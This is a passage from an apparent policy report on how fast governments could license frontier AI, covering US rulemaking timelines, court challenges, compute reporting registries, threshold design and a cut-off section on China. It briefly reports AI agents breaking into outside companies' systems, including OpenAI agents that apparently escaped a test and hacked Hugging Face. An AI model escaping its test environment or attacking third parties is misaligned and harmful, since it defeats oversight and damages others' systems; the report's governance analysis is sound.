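A finished text does not produce a majority. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been available since September 2025, and in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, its sponsors were still asking for a vote. Supporters of advance drafting can reply that majorities sometimes appear suddenly and then disappear. Solender notes that cross-party lawmaking now happens most often in crises. If one came, Congress would vote on whatever text was at hand, which could be as thin as the Treasury's three pages in 2008. Early drafts also draw objections while there is time to address them. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the sponsors had improved FRONTIER after substantial feedback on the June draft.

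Writing a licensing bill from nothing would plausibly take two to six months, given that Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to revise an existing draft. Having a bill ready would save that time if a crisis provided the votes, and the bill could then pass in about two weeks. Without a crisis, the drafting time would hardly matter, because the bill would spend far longer waiting for a majority.

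Drafts also go out of date. According to Kaplan, FRONTIER's threshold of 10^26 operations would already miss most of the 2026 Claude models. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, even though it directs them to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The June draft's scope went out of date even faster. Its table of contents has no section on emergency orders, whereas FRONTIER, which came out after the government's action against Anthropic, has a long one.

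Drafters can leave room for change by writing less into the statute. A law could set an initial threshold, let the regulator raise or lower it, and let the regulator designate individual models based on their capabilities. The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008 defined troubled assets broadly, which allowed the Treasury to buy shares in banks when its first plan, to buy mortgage assets, turned out to be wrong. The drawback is that officials get more discretion.

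Laws passed in a hurry tend to give the government too much power, and people apply them badly. In 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service checked the first cases brought under the Coronavirus Act's powers over potentially infectious people and found that every charge was wrong. A government without a draft can still pass a law in a hurry, but it has to write the law in a hurry too. If a draft is published in advance, lawyers and opponents can examine it for months, and its drafters can write in the limits that MPs and members of Congress had to insist on at the last minute in 1939, 2008 and 2020.

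Drafting the law in advance also gives companies time to try to shape it. In October, Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) quotes critics who objected to a technology firm proposing how many lives must be at stake before the government can act. Such a narrow standard might suit an emergency order, but it would defeat the purpose of a licensing law.

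Drafters cannot fill every gap in advance. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation and found that its main duties, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. A licensing bill has the same problem if it tells an agency to refuse unsafe models without a way to measure safety. The bill can bring such duties into force in stages, with reporting first and refusals only once the regulator has adopted a test, so that legislators can pass it before the methods are ready.

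## From statute to enforceable rule in the United States

After Congress passes a licensing law, an agency has to write rules before it can enforce most of the law. Agencies usually take one to four years to write a major rule. A government in a hurry could plausibly finish a licensing rule in a year and a half to two years, or in nine to twelve months if it had a draft ready. It could have a temporary version in force within two or three months if Congress let the rule take effect before the public commented.

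### The steps of a rulemaking

The basic notice-and-comment procedure comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Presidents and later Congresses have added economic analysis, White House review and a waiting period.

Lawyers, economists and technical staff first draft the rule's text and a preamble explaining it. If the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, they usually have to compare its costs and benefits too. Nobody has a good figure for how long drafting takes, because officials often work on an issue for years before the official start. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed cases in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). In most of them, reaching a proposal took at least as long as everything after it.

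The agency then sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules. OIRA generally has 90 days to review a rule. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* puts the typical review at about two and a half months. OIRA historically did not review the rules of independent commissions such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but a presidential order ended that exemption in February 2025. Making the AI regulator an independent commission would therefore not avoid the review, unless Congress wrote an exemption into the law.

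After OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes it and takes comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. It then has to answer every significant objection, either by changing the rule or by explaining why it won't. Transportation Department officials told GAO that they need about a year and a half from the end of the comment period to the final rule. If the agency doesn't answer an objection properly, a court can suspend the rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to answer one objection properly. An agency that changes the rule too much after the comment period has to propose it again, because courts expect the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal.

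OIRA reviews the final version too. Its reviews led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules that GAO checked, so the agency needs time to revise its rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, a major rule normally can't take effect until 60 days after publication, which gives Congress time to consider repealing it. A rule counts as major if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year or to do significant harm to competition or innovation. A licensing rule for frontier AI would almost certainly qualify.

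### How long agencies have taken

GAO's 2009 study examined 16 rules that agencies had finalized between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Averages varied widely by agency, from just over a year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules OIRA did not review at the time, to just over three years at the Transportation Department, five and a half at the EPA, and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. GAO picked two rules at random from each of eight offices and warned that they did not represent all rules.

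Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, used a much larger dataset, drawn from more than 20 years of the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules. Its *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) reports that "economically significant" rules, roughly those above the $100 million line, took 2.4 years on average, and those finished in 2015 took 3.4 years. When the agency asked for comments before it had a proposal, the average rose to 4.4 years. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* points out that the extra round of comments may not have caused the delay, since agencies may use it mostly for difficult rules.

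The Cato Institute found shorter times for 361 major rules issued between 2005 and 2014. The median rule took 401 days, about 13 months. Almost half took less than a year, but 40 took more than five years.

GAO's figure is the highest partly because GAO counted from when agencies began work, which can be long before a rule appears in the Unified Agenda. Its sample also consisted mostly of health, safety and environmental rules. Public Citizen and Cato both counted from the first listing in the Agenda, so their figures probably differ mainly because Public Citizen reported an average and Cato a median. If nine rules take one year each and a tenth takes 14, the median is one year and the average is 2.3. Cato also included 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal, but leaving them out raises the median only to 440 days. Its sample covered the agency that runs Medicare, whose median rule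 took just over a year, as well as the EPA's air office, which typically took two and a half.

More recent figures are patchy. *Regulatory Velocity*, an unofficial tracker from frtracker.app, gives a median of 168 days from proposal to final rule for 100 rules. That excludes the time spent drafting the proposal, and most of those rules were probably less contentious than a licensing rule would be.

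A first licensing rule for frontier AI would resemble the slow rules because it would be technical, new and expensive for powerful companies. But political priority can speed up rulemaking. Cato counted 61 major rules that agencies finished by the end of 2012 under two 2010 laws, the Dodd-Frank Act on banking and the Affordable Care Act on health insurance. Agencies still missed many of Dodd-Frank's deadlines.

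A slow rule may also not be finished until after a presidential election. If Congress passed a licensing law in mid-2027 and the agency took Public Citizen's average of 2.4 years, the rule would appear in late 2029, under the next president. GAO found that since 1981, whenever the White House changed parties, the new administration had asked agencies to delay rules its predecessor had just published.

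### The FRONTIER Act's 180 days

The FRONTIER Act would require three rules within 180 days. They would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, a licensing procedure for verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger new duties. All three would go through notice and comment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

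If each of the two White House reviews takes 60 days and the comment period lasts another 60, they use all 180 days. The agency would have no time to write the proposal, read the comments or revise the rule. If the rule were major, it would then take effect on day 240 at the earliest.

Recent reviews have sometimes been faster. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) lists 20 finished reviews of NRC rules, which took between 11 and 211 days, with a median of about 50. The tracker's own average of 70 days includes four unfinished reviews, one of which had lasted 358 days. Two 50-day reviews and a 30-day comment period would leave 50 days for all the writing. If each review took 20 days, the agency would have 110 days.

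An established agency with a good draft might manage that. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new office would have to write all three rules at once. The bill saves some time by letting the Commerce Secretary appoint the head of the office without a Senate vote.

White House review accounts for so much of this schedule only because the deadline is so short. In Legal Planet's comparison of several years of data, OIRA's formal review made up about 6% of the time agencies spent on economically significant rules. In an ordinary rulemaking, most of the time goes into the agency's own work and into disputes that outsiders can't see.

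If the office missed the deadline, it could still issue the rules. Someone affected by the delay could ask a court to order it to act, though judges often respond by setting a new timetable. Meanwhile, the largest developers could not meet their duty to hire a licensed verifier, because there would be no procedure for licensing one.

### Legal ways to go faster

An agency can skip the proposal and the comment period if it has "good cause," meaning that these steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It usually does this by issuing an interim final rule. In a review covering 2013 to 2025, GAO found that agencies sped up 55 major rules in response to COVID-19 and cited good cause for 41 of them. Agencies asked for comments on 99% of the interim final rules that GAO examined.

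Courts interpret good cause narrowly, and an agency generally can't rely on an emergency that its own delay created. But in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted a good cause claim for a rule requiring health workers to be vaccinated, although officials had spent two months writing it. A regulator facing the imminent release of a dangerous model might have a similar case. A pause could weaken that case, because developers would already have stopped, and judges could ask why the public should not have 30 days to comment. The regulator's best answer would probably be that the pause had a fixed end date and that comments would come too late.

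Congress can remove this legal risk by waiving notice and comment for the first set of rules. It did so in March 2020 for the Paycheck Protection Program, which provided pandemic loans to small businesses. The Small Business Administration had 15 days to write the rules and released the first one within a week. It then had to issue more than a dozen others to fill gaps and change details. Few companies sue over rules that offer them forgivable loans, so the program is better evidence of how quickly an agency can write rules than of how well a licensing rule would survive in court. Even with a waiver, the agency must still act reasonably, and it will have less evidence that it considered objections if it hasn't heard any.

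The Administrative Procedure Act has exemptions of its own. One covers military and foreign affairs, which helps with export controls but would be hard to apply to the domestic release of a model. Another covers an agency's own procedures. In November 2025, the NRC used an immediately effective rule to remove hearing provisions and other text that it considered redundant, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). A licensing office could probably use such a rule to set where developers file applications and how it handles them, but not to decide which models need a license.

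A direct final rule takes effect automatically unless someone files a significant objection, so it works for uncontroversial changes. When the NRC tried to repeal a group of old requirements this way, objections forced it to hold back the repeal of the one on aircraft striking reactors. It finalized that part in April 2026, three months after the rest. Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reports that the final version delayed the repeal until April 2027 and allowed a further extension. A licensing rule would draw objections within days, so this route would not work for it.

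Preparing a draft before the law passes is safer. Officials are free to work on a proposal, a cost estimate and a list of likely objections while a bill is still in Congress. They have to adjust the draft to the final law and remain willing to change it after comments. This could remove most of the drafting time, which GAO's cases suggest is often half the total or more.

AI may help with some of the rulemaking. The NRC uses it to sort and process public comments, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*. Current models could probably also produce a competent first draft of a rule in hours, but officials would still have to choose the policy and defend the reasons in court. AI also makes long, detailed objections much easier to write.

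### The nuclear rule overhaul

The NRC's recent attempt to write many licensing rules quickly shows how much of this is achievable. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to overhaul its regulations. It had nine months to publish proposed rules and 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to issue final ones. The NRC says it normally completed three to six rules a year and took five to seven years on each. A year after the order, it had 33 rules in progress and had moved staff from lower-priority work.

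The NRC missed the deadline for more than half of the rules in its overhaul. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that officials still said they were on target in March 2026. By May the chairman, Ho Nieh, had conceded that some rules would be late. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that, as of September 1, 15 of the 28 rules had planned completion dates after the deadline, 14 of them between January and March 2027. Murphy reported in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026) that Nieh expected the work to continue "well into next year."

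The late rules include the most important ones, such as new radiation limits, a licensing route for very small reactors and the main revision of reactor licensing. The NRC did not propose that revision until July 2026. It is 553 pages long, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). Many of the rules the NRC finished on time covered narrower matters, such as hearings, fees and freedom of information requests.

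One rule that did meet the deadline lets companies support their license applications with test data from government demonstration reactors. The NRC sent the draft to the White House in February 2026, almost nine months after the order. OIRA cleared it in 11 days, the fastest review on the tracker. The NRC published the draft on April 2 and received 136 comments over about a month. It announced the final rule on October 22, to take effect 30 days after publication (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Even with almost no delay at the first White House review, this fairly narrow rule took 17 months from the president's order to the final announcement.

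Both the agency and the White House contributed to the delays. In March the NRC planned to publish the main reactor-licensing proposal on April 20, according to its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, but it did not send the draft to OIRA until a month after that date. OIRA then took 41 days to review it. The White House held up the environmental review proposal, which the NRC submitted in March and OIRA kept for 104 days.

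The NRC did meet a much longer deadline. In January 2019 Congress told it to write a licensing framework for new types of reactor, known as Part 53, by the end of 2027. The agency finished in March 2026, about 21 months early but more than seven years after the law. Since it had almost nine years, meeting the deadline is little evidence of speed. The framework was new and had to work for many designs, as a first licensing rule for AI would.

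An AI licensing office would have fewer rules to write than the NRC, perhaps three instead of 28, and no decades-old regulations to reconcile. But the NRC already had lawyers and engineers, and Nieh said much of the technical groundwork had been under way for more than a decade. Many of the NRC's new rules also loosen requirements. In October 2025 the White House set shorter review times for deregulatory rules, according to Morgan Lewis, and a new license requirement would not qualify for them.

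### An estimate for a licensing rule

The NRC's experience suggests that a high-priority rule takes 17 to 22 months at an agency that already has its staff. The estimates below are in months from the passage of the law and assume that the AI regulator also has its core staff.

| Step | Written from scratch | Draft ready | Draft ready, comment period waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the proposal | 6–9 | 1 | 1–2 |
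| First White House review | 2 | 1–2 | 1 |
| Comment period | 2 | 1–2 | After the rule takes effect |
| Answering comments and revising | 4–6 | 3–4 | After the rule takes effect |
| Second White House review | 1–2 | 1 | After the rule takes effect |
| Delay for major rules | 2 | 2 | Waived |
| Total | 17–23 | 9–12 | 2–3 |

These are estimates for a government that treats the rule as urgent. Otherwise, Public Citizen's average of 2.4 years is a better guide. The middle column is untested for AI and depends on White House officials clearing the rule quickly twice. The last column produces a temporary rule, and the agency would spend most of the following year answering comments and replacing it with a permanent one. Waiving the 60-day delay requires good cause or a clause in the licensing law.

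### When developers sue

Developers have to comply with a rule while a lawsuit against it continues, unless a court puts the rule on hold (a stay) or the agency postpones it. Under the FRONTIER Act, breaking the reporting and verification rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, so few companies would ignore them and hope to win in court.

Courts grant a stay when the challenger will probably win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. They also weigh the public interest. A developer could argue that a delayed release would permanently lose it customers, and the government would reply that nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model. A judge who was unsure about the law would give that reply considerable weight.

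A legal challenge can stop a rule quickly, as two cases from 2024 show. A tax services firm sued the Federal Trade Commission on the day the agency banned most noncompete agreements. A Texas judge struck down the ban nationwide four months later, 15 days before it was due to take effect. The Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality rules in April 2024, but a federal appeals court suspended them that summer and struck them down in January 2025, so they never took effect. An agency can also suspend its own rule, as the SEC did with its climate disclosure rule in April 2024, four weeks after adopting it. Under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule the following year.

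If judges let a rule stand while they consider it, the case can take much longer. A suit that starts in an appeals court often takes about a year, while one that starts in a district court and is then appealed can easily take two or three. Congress chooses the route, and it sends challenges to NRC rules straight to an appeals court, with 60 days to file. The FRONTIER Act names a court for disputes over emergency orders, but its sponsors' summary names none for disputes over the rules. Those would presumably start in district court, and a developer or trade group could sue in its home state. The usual time limit to sue is six years. Since *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), that period starts when the rule first injures the company, so a startup founded in 2035 could challenge a rule from 2028.

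In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions but left open whether courts can strike down an agency rule for everyone. Judges can also send a flawed rule back to the agency and leave it in force while the agency fixes it. They are more likely to do so if the flaw looks fixable and removing the rule would cause disruption.

#### Loper Bright and the wording of the law

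For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. If a licensing law covered "highly capable" models without defining the term, an agency could spend a year working out a definition and then lose in court because a judge read the term differently.

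The Court still lets Congress expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. Judges then check only whether the agency stayed within that power and acted reasonably. The FRONTIER Act does this for modified models by ordering a rule that sets the criteria. Its test for acceptable risk is more open to challenge. A developer's safeguards must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a judge might disagree with the agency about what that comparison involves.

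Judges are also skeptical when an agency claims a vast new power based on vague statutory language. An explicit licensing law would largely avoid this problem, but a license requirement based on an old statute such as the Defense Production Act would not.

#### Free speech

Developers would probably also argue that a licensing rule violates the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. A developer that wants to publish its model could claim the same protection for the weights. The government would answer that the weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, and that it is regulating what the model does. Courts have not settled the matter. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined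 to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

Developers could challenge reporting duties on a different ground, that the government is forcing them to speak. Courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A rule that requires a developer to publish its opinion of its model's dangers is therefore more vulnerable than one that requires it to report the amount of training compute. Confidential reports to the regulator would probably be easier to defend in court than public ones.

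If a court treated releasing a model as speech, a license would be a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. Prior restraints rarely survive in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide by a short deadline, that a judge rule promptly, and that the government carry the burden of proof. Congress could write these protections into a licensing law without adding much time. But a new regulator would find the deadline difficult to meet, because it could not keep an application waiting while it worked out how to test the model.

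## Setting up compute reporting and a registry

A government can start collecting reports from AI developers long before it can license them. The US government and California each had a reporting duty in place within about three months of signing the order or law behind it. Keeping the duty in place has been harder. No government appears to check a developer's compute figures against its chips or its electricity use.

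### What developers report

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the reports covered the training, who owned and held the weights, how the company protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

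California requires much less reporting about training. Under SB 53, its frontier AI law, developers send reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of their risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for both, where members of the public can also report incidents. Developers post their safety frameworks and their reports on new models on their own websites. They don't have to tell the state when they start a large training run or how much compute it used.

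The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with the federal government. Starting one year after the bill became law, they would need a current statement on file with the Commerce Department to build or operate a frontier model, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. The statement would cover only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The department would have 180 days to build separate channels for incident reports and for quarterly summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, but none of these filings would give officials a list of training runs.

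### What turns filings into a registry

A registry needs a separate identifier for each developer, model, training run and data center so that officials can connect one filing to another. Every company has to count compute in the same way. Otherwise one developer might count only the first stage of training while another adds fine-tuning and the compute used to generate training data. Developers also have to update their entries when a run grows, moves or ends. Officials can then look up which runs above the threshold are under way, and where, without reading every filing and phoning the companies.

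Compute reporting and a registry are manageable because there are few frontier developers. In 2024 the Commerce Department expected its permanent reporting rule to affect no more than 15 companies. Larger registries take years to set up. Congress ordered a federal registry of company owners in January 2021, and the Treasury opened it in January 2024, expecting reports from about 32 million companies in the first year. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies, the great majority of the expected filers.

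An AI registry could be much smaller, but it would need better security because a thief or a foreign intelligence service would value a list of the largest clusters, what they are training and how their owners guard them. A secure system for 15 companies could plausibly be ready in three to six months. Until then, officials could take reports by hand.

### The two federal attempts

Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require the reports. The department had begun requiring them by Monday, January 29, 2024, the day after the deadline. It moved this fast because the Defense Production Act let it send companies questions without writing a rule first. The department does not appear to have published how many companies answered, and the order gave officials no right to enter a data center to check the answers.

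The permanent rule was much slower. The department proposed it on September 11, 2024, more than ten months after the order. It would have required companies to report each quarter whether they had a large cluster or a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. The department would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The rule was still unfinished on January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. Even an urgent rule takes nine to twelve months to go from proposal to taking effect, so the department would have had to propose this one by April 2024 for it to be in force before Trump took office.

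A related rule on cloud computing took even longer. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department had 180 days to propose a rule but took three years, until January 29, 2024. By then Biden's order had expanded the rule, which would also require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

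The cloud rule would have let officials compare a developer's account of a training run with the cloud company's report, though only for foreign customers.

### The European Union

The EU took more than five years to establish a reporting duty that it could enforce with fines. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force on August 1, 2024. Since August 2, 2025, developers have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models a year later, on August 2, 2026. Developers whose models were already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

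The EU also comes closest to a registry of models. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models it considers a systemic risk. It can demand technical documents and, since August 2026, evaluate a model itself. In the first year, it could receive notifications but not fine a developer for withholding one. It does not appear to have published a count of notifications.

### California, New York and Illinois

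California's SB 53 went from proposal to working law in just under a year. It was proposed on January 7, 2025 and enacted on September 29, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and took effect 94 days later, on January 1, 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report, under the statutory text on Counsel Stack, but has no right to inspect a developer's computers. The office's first annual summary is due in 2027, and no count of reports appears to be public yet.

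SB 53 did not cover the most important incident of its first year. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). The law's definition of an incident may also have excluded the hack, because a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition and gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days.

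OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing. New California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for an urgency clause (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally close the gap in January 2028, about 18 months after the hack.

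New York allowed more time to prepare. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027 (Fox News, 2026). Developers will then have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state is creating an oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The extra months give New York time to hire staff, whereas California gave the work to an existing office.

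Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Much work remains after a portal opens. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, appeared ten months after the law took effect. It still treated how to sort incident reports by urgency, and even which companies to cover, as design decisions for the state to make.

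### Checking reports against chips, data centers and power

The simplest check on a reported compute figure is to compare it with the most computation the chips could have done, which is the number of chips times their speed times how long the developer used them. For example, a developer might report a training run of 5×10^25 operations on 20,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second. If it used the chips for 145 days, they could have done about 10^26 operations, twice the reported figure. The developer then has to account for the other half, perhaps with records of customers it served or of time when the chips were idle.

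Officials can find the number of chips from sales records, cloud contracts or a count on site, and roughly check it against electricity use. A cluster of 20,000 chips draws perhaps 25 to 30 megawatts with cooling, so meter readings can show that it is larger than its owner reported, or that it ran during a month when its owner said it was idle. But officials can't tell from the readings whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, and the meter would not record compute that a developer rents elsewhere.

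Biden's order would have missed some important clusters. It covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 chips if each has a maximum of 10^15. The cluster of 20,000 chips is well below that threshold, but it could finish a reportable run of 10^26 operations in five months.

To find out what the chips were doing, auditors need the developer's own logs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure:

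1. The developer logs every job with its chip-hours, its user, the type of chip and, where relevant, the model and data.
2. It converts the different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into work that makes AI more capable and work that doesn't.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

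Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand a developer that wanted to cheat. Such a developer might use outside compute or label capability research as something else. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with such a developer. If that means 6% of all the developer's compute, a developer with a million chips could leave 60,000 unreported. At the same speed as before, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in 48 days. An error of that size would be small enough to verify a slowdown but too large to rule out a secret training run.

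Audited disclosures are nonetheless useful for more than licensing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips depends on them, because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. Developers have begun to disclose some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a breakdown of the company's compute and a plan to embed outside evaluators who would verify such figures.

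### The time for each stage

The times below run from the day the president or governor signs the order or law.

| Stage | Estimated time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving self-reports | 3 months | 91 days under Executive Order 14110; 94 days in California |
| Making the duty permanent | No extra time if the statute contains it; 20–23 months by federal rule | The Commerce Department took over ten months to propose its rule, and the remaining steps need nine to twelve |
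| Verifying reports | 6–12 months for checks on paper; 18–36 months for audits of logs and chip counts | Mostly judgment, since no government has done it |

The first estimate is the most reliable, but California moved quickly partly because it used an existing office. An agency that also has to recruit staff would probably need closer to a year, as in New York.

Putting the reporting duty in the statute saves the most time and better protects the duty from a change of president. The statute has to specify who reports, what they report and by when, or the duty still can't take effect until an agency issues a rule.

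Document checks can start early because sales records and electricity bills already exist. Audits take longer because developers first have to keep their logs in a common form, and the government has to decide who may do the audits. California's two audit laws of 2026 don't require developers to accept an audit, but their deadlines suggest how long the preparation could take. According to Moses, the criteria for state-approved auditors are due in May 2027, and AI auditors will have to register starting in 2029. Governor Newsom told state agencies in September to move faster.

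### Thresholds that go out of date

In October 2025, when SB 53 was new, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, but it expected other major labs to pass that threshold soon. It also noted that the law would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. According to Kaplan, most new Claude models were still below the threshold fourteen months later.

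A broader count of compute would not bring those models under the bill. The FRONTIER Act already adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts) to the total for the original run, and backslashN noted that Anthropic's figures include this later training too. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models might still have used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic could therefore come under the bill even if most of its models did not.

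Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to the EU's figure of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected on November 30 that this could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, at least for Claude. His concern about smaller developers depends more on what the law requires of them. A two-page notification would take a small developer very little work, but a license application could take months.

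A lower threshold also makes verification harder. At 10^25 operations, officials would be looking for 20,000 chips running for about two weeks instead of 145 days, or for only 2,000 chips running for the full 145 days. The smaller cluster would need about 3 megawatts, as many ordinary data centers do.

Whoever writes the threshold also has to decide who may change it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a way to replace the measure as well as the number. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators removed that power, along with audits that were to start in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the state's technology department will send the legislature annual recommendations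 from 2027. If legislators acted on the first recommendations in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028.

### Spending and capability triggers

A spending trigger covers companies instead of models. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper recommends this approach and compares it to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

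Even if training became more efficient, the leading developers would not soon fall below such a threshold. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, or more than $100 million a day, on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

A spending trigger adds little to the lead time if the statute defines it, since companies already keep accounts. If the regulator had to define AI spending by rule, the first reports would be delayed until it did so. The trigger's main weakness is that a small team could cheaply retrain a powerful model that someone else had published and stay far below the spending threshold. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers don't fix its compute problem either, because they apply only to a company that has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations.

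A capability trigger tracks danger most closely, but someone has to measure the capability first. The EU combines a compute threshold with a capability trigger. Third Way's *What are frontier AI models* explains that the European Commission can designate individual models below 10^25 operations based on their capabilities. Officials can begin designating a model as soon as they have convincing evidence about it. Testing the capabilities of every model requires a working test procedure, and waiting for one could delay reporting by a year or more.

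A regulator could ask for pretraining loss in the first reports, because developers already record it. This loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and the common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed would depend partly on it. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, so it would miss progress that developers make at that stage. For the results to be comparable, companies would also all have to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

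Reporting and licensing can have different triggers. A statute could require every developer that spends above a set amount to report all its large training runs from the third month, however much compute they used. The regulator could then use a year or more of those reports to set the threshold for licenses.

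## How China built its filing system for algorithms and generative AI

China opened a national registry of algorithms in 2022, and by the end of August 2023 officials were using it to decide which chatbots the public could use. It is the closest any large country has come to a working licensing system for AI models. China set it up quickly, partly because its reviewers look mainly for forbidden content.

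### Three sets of rules in two years

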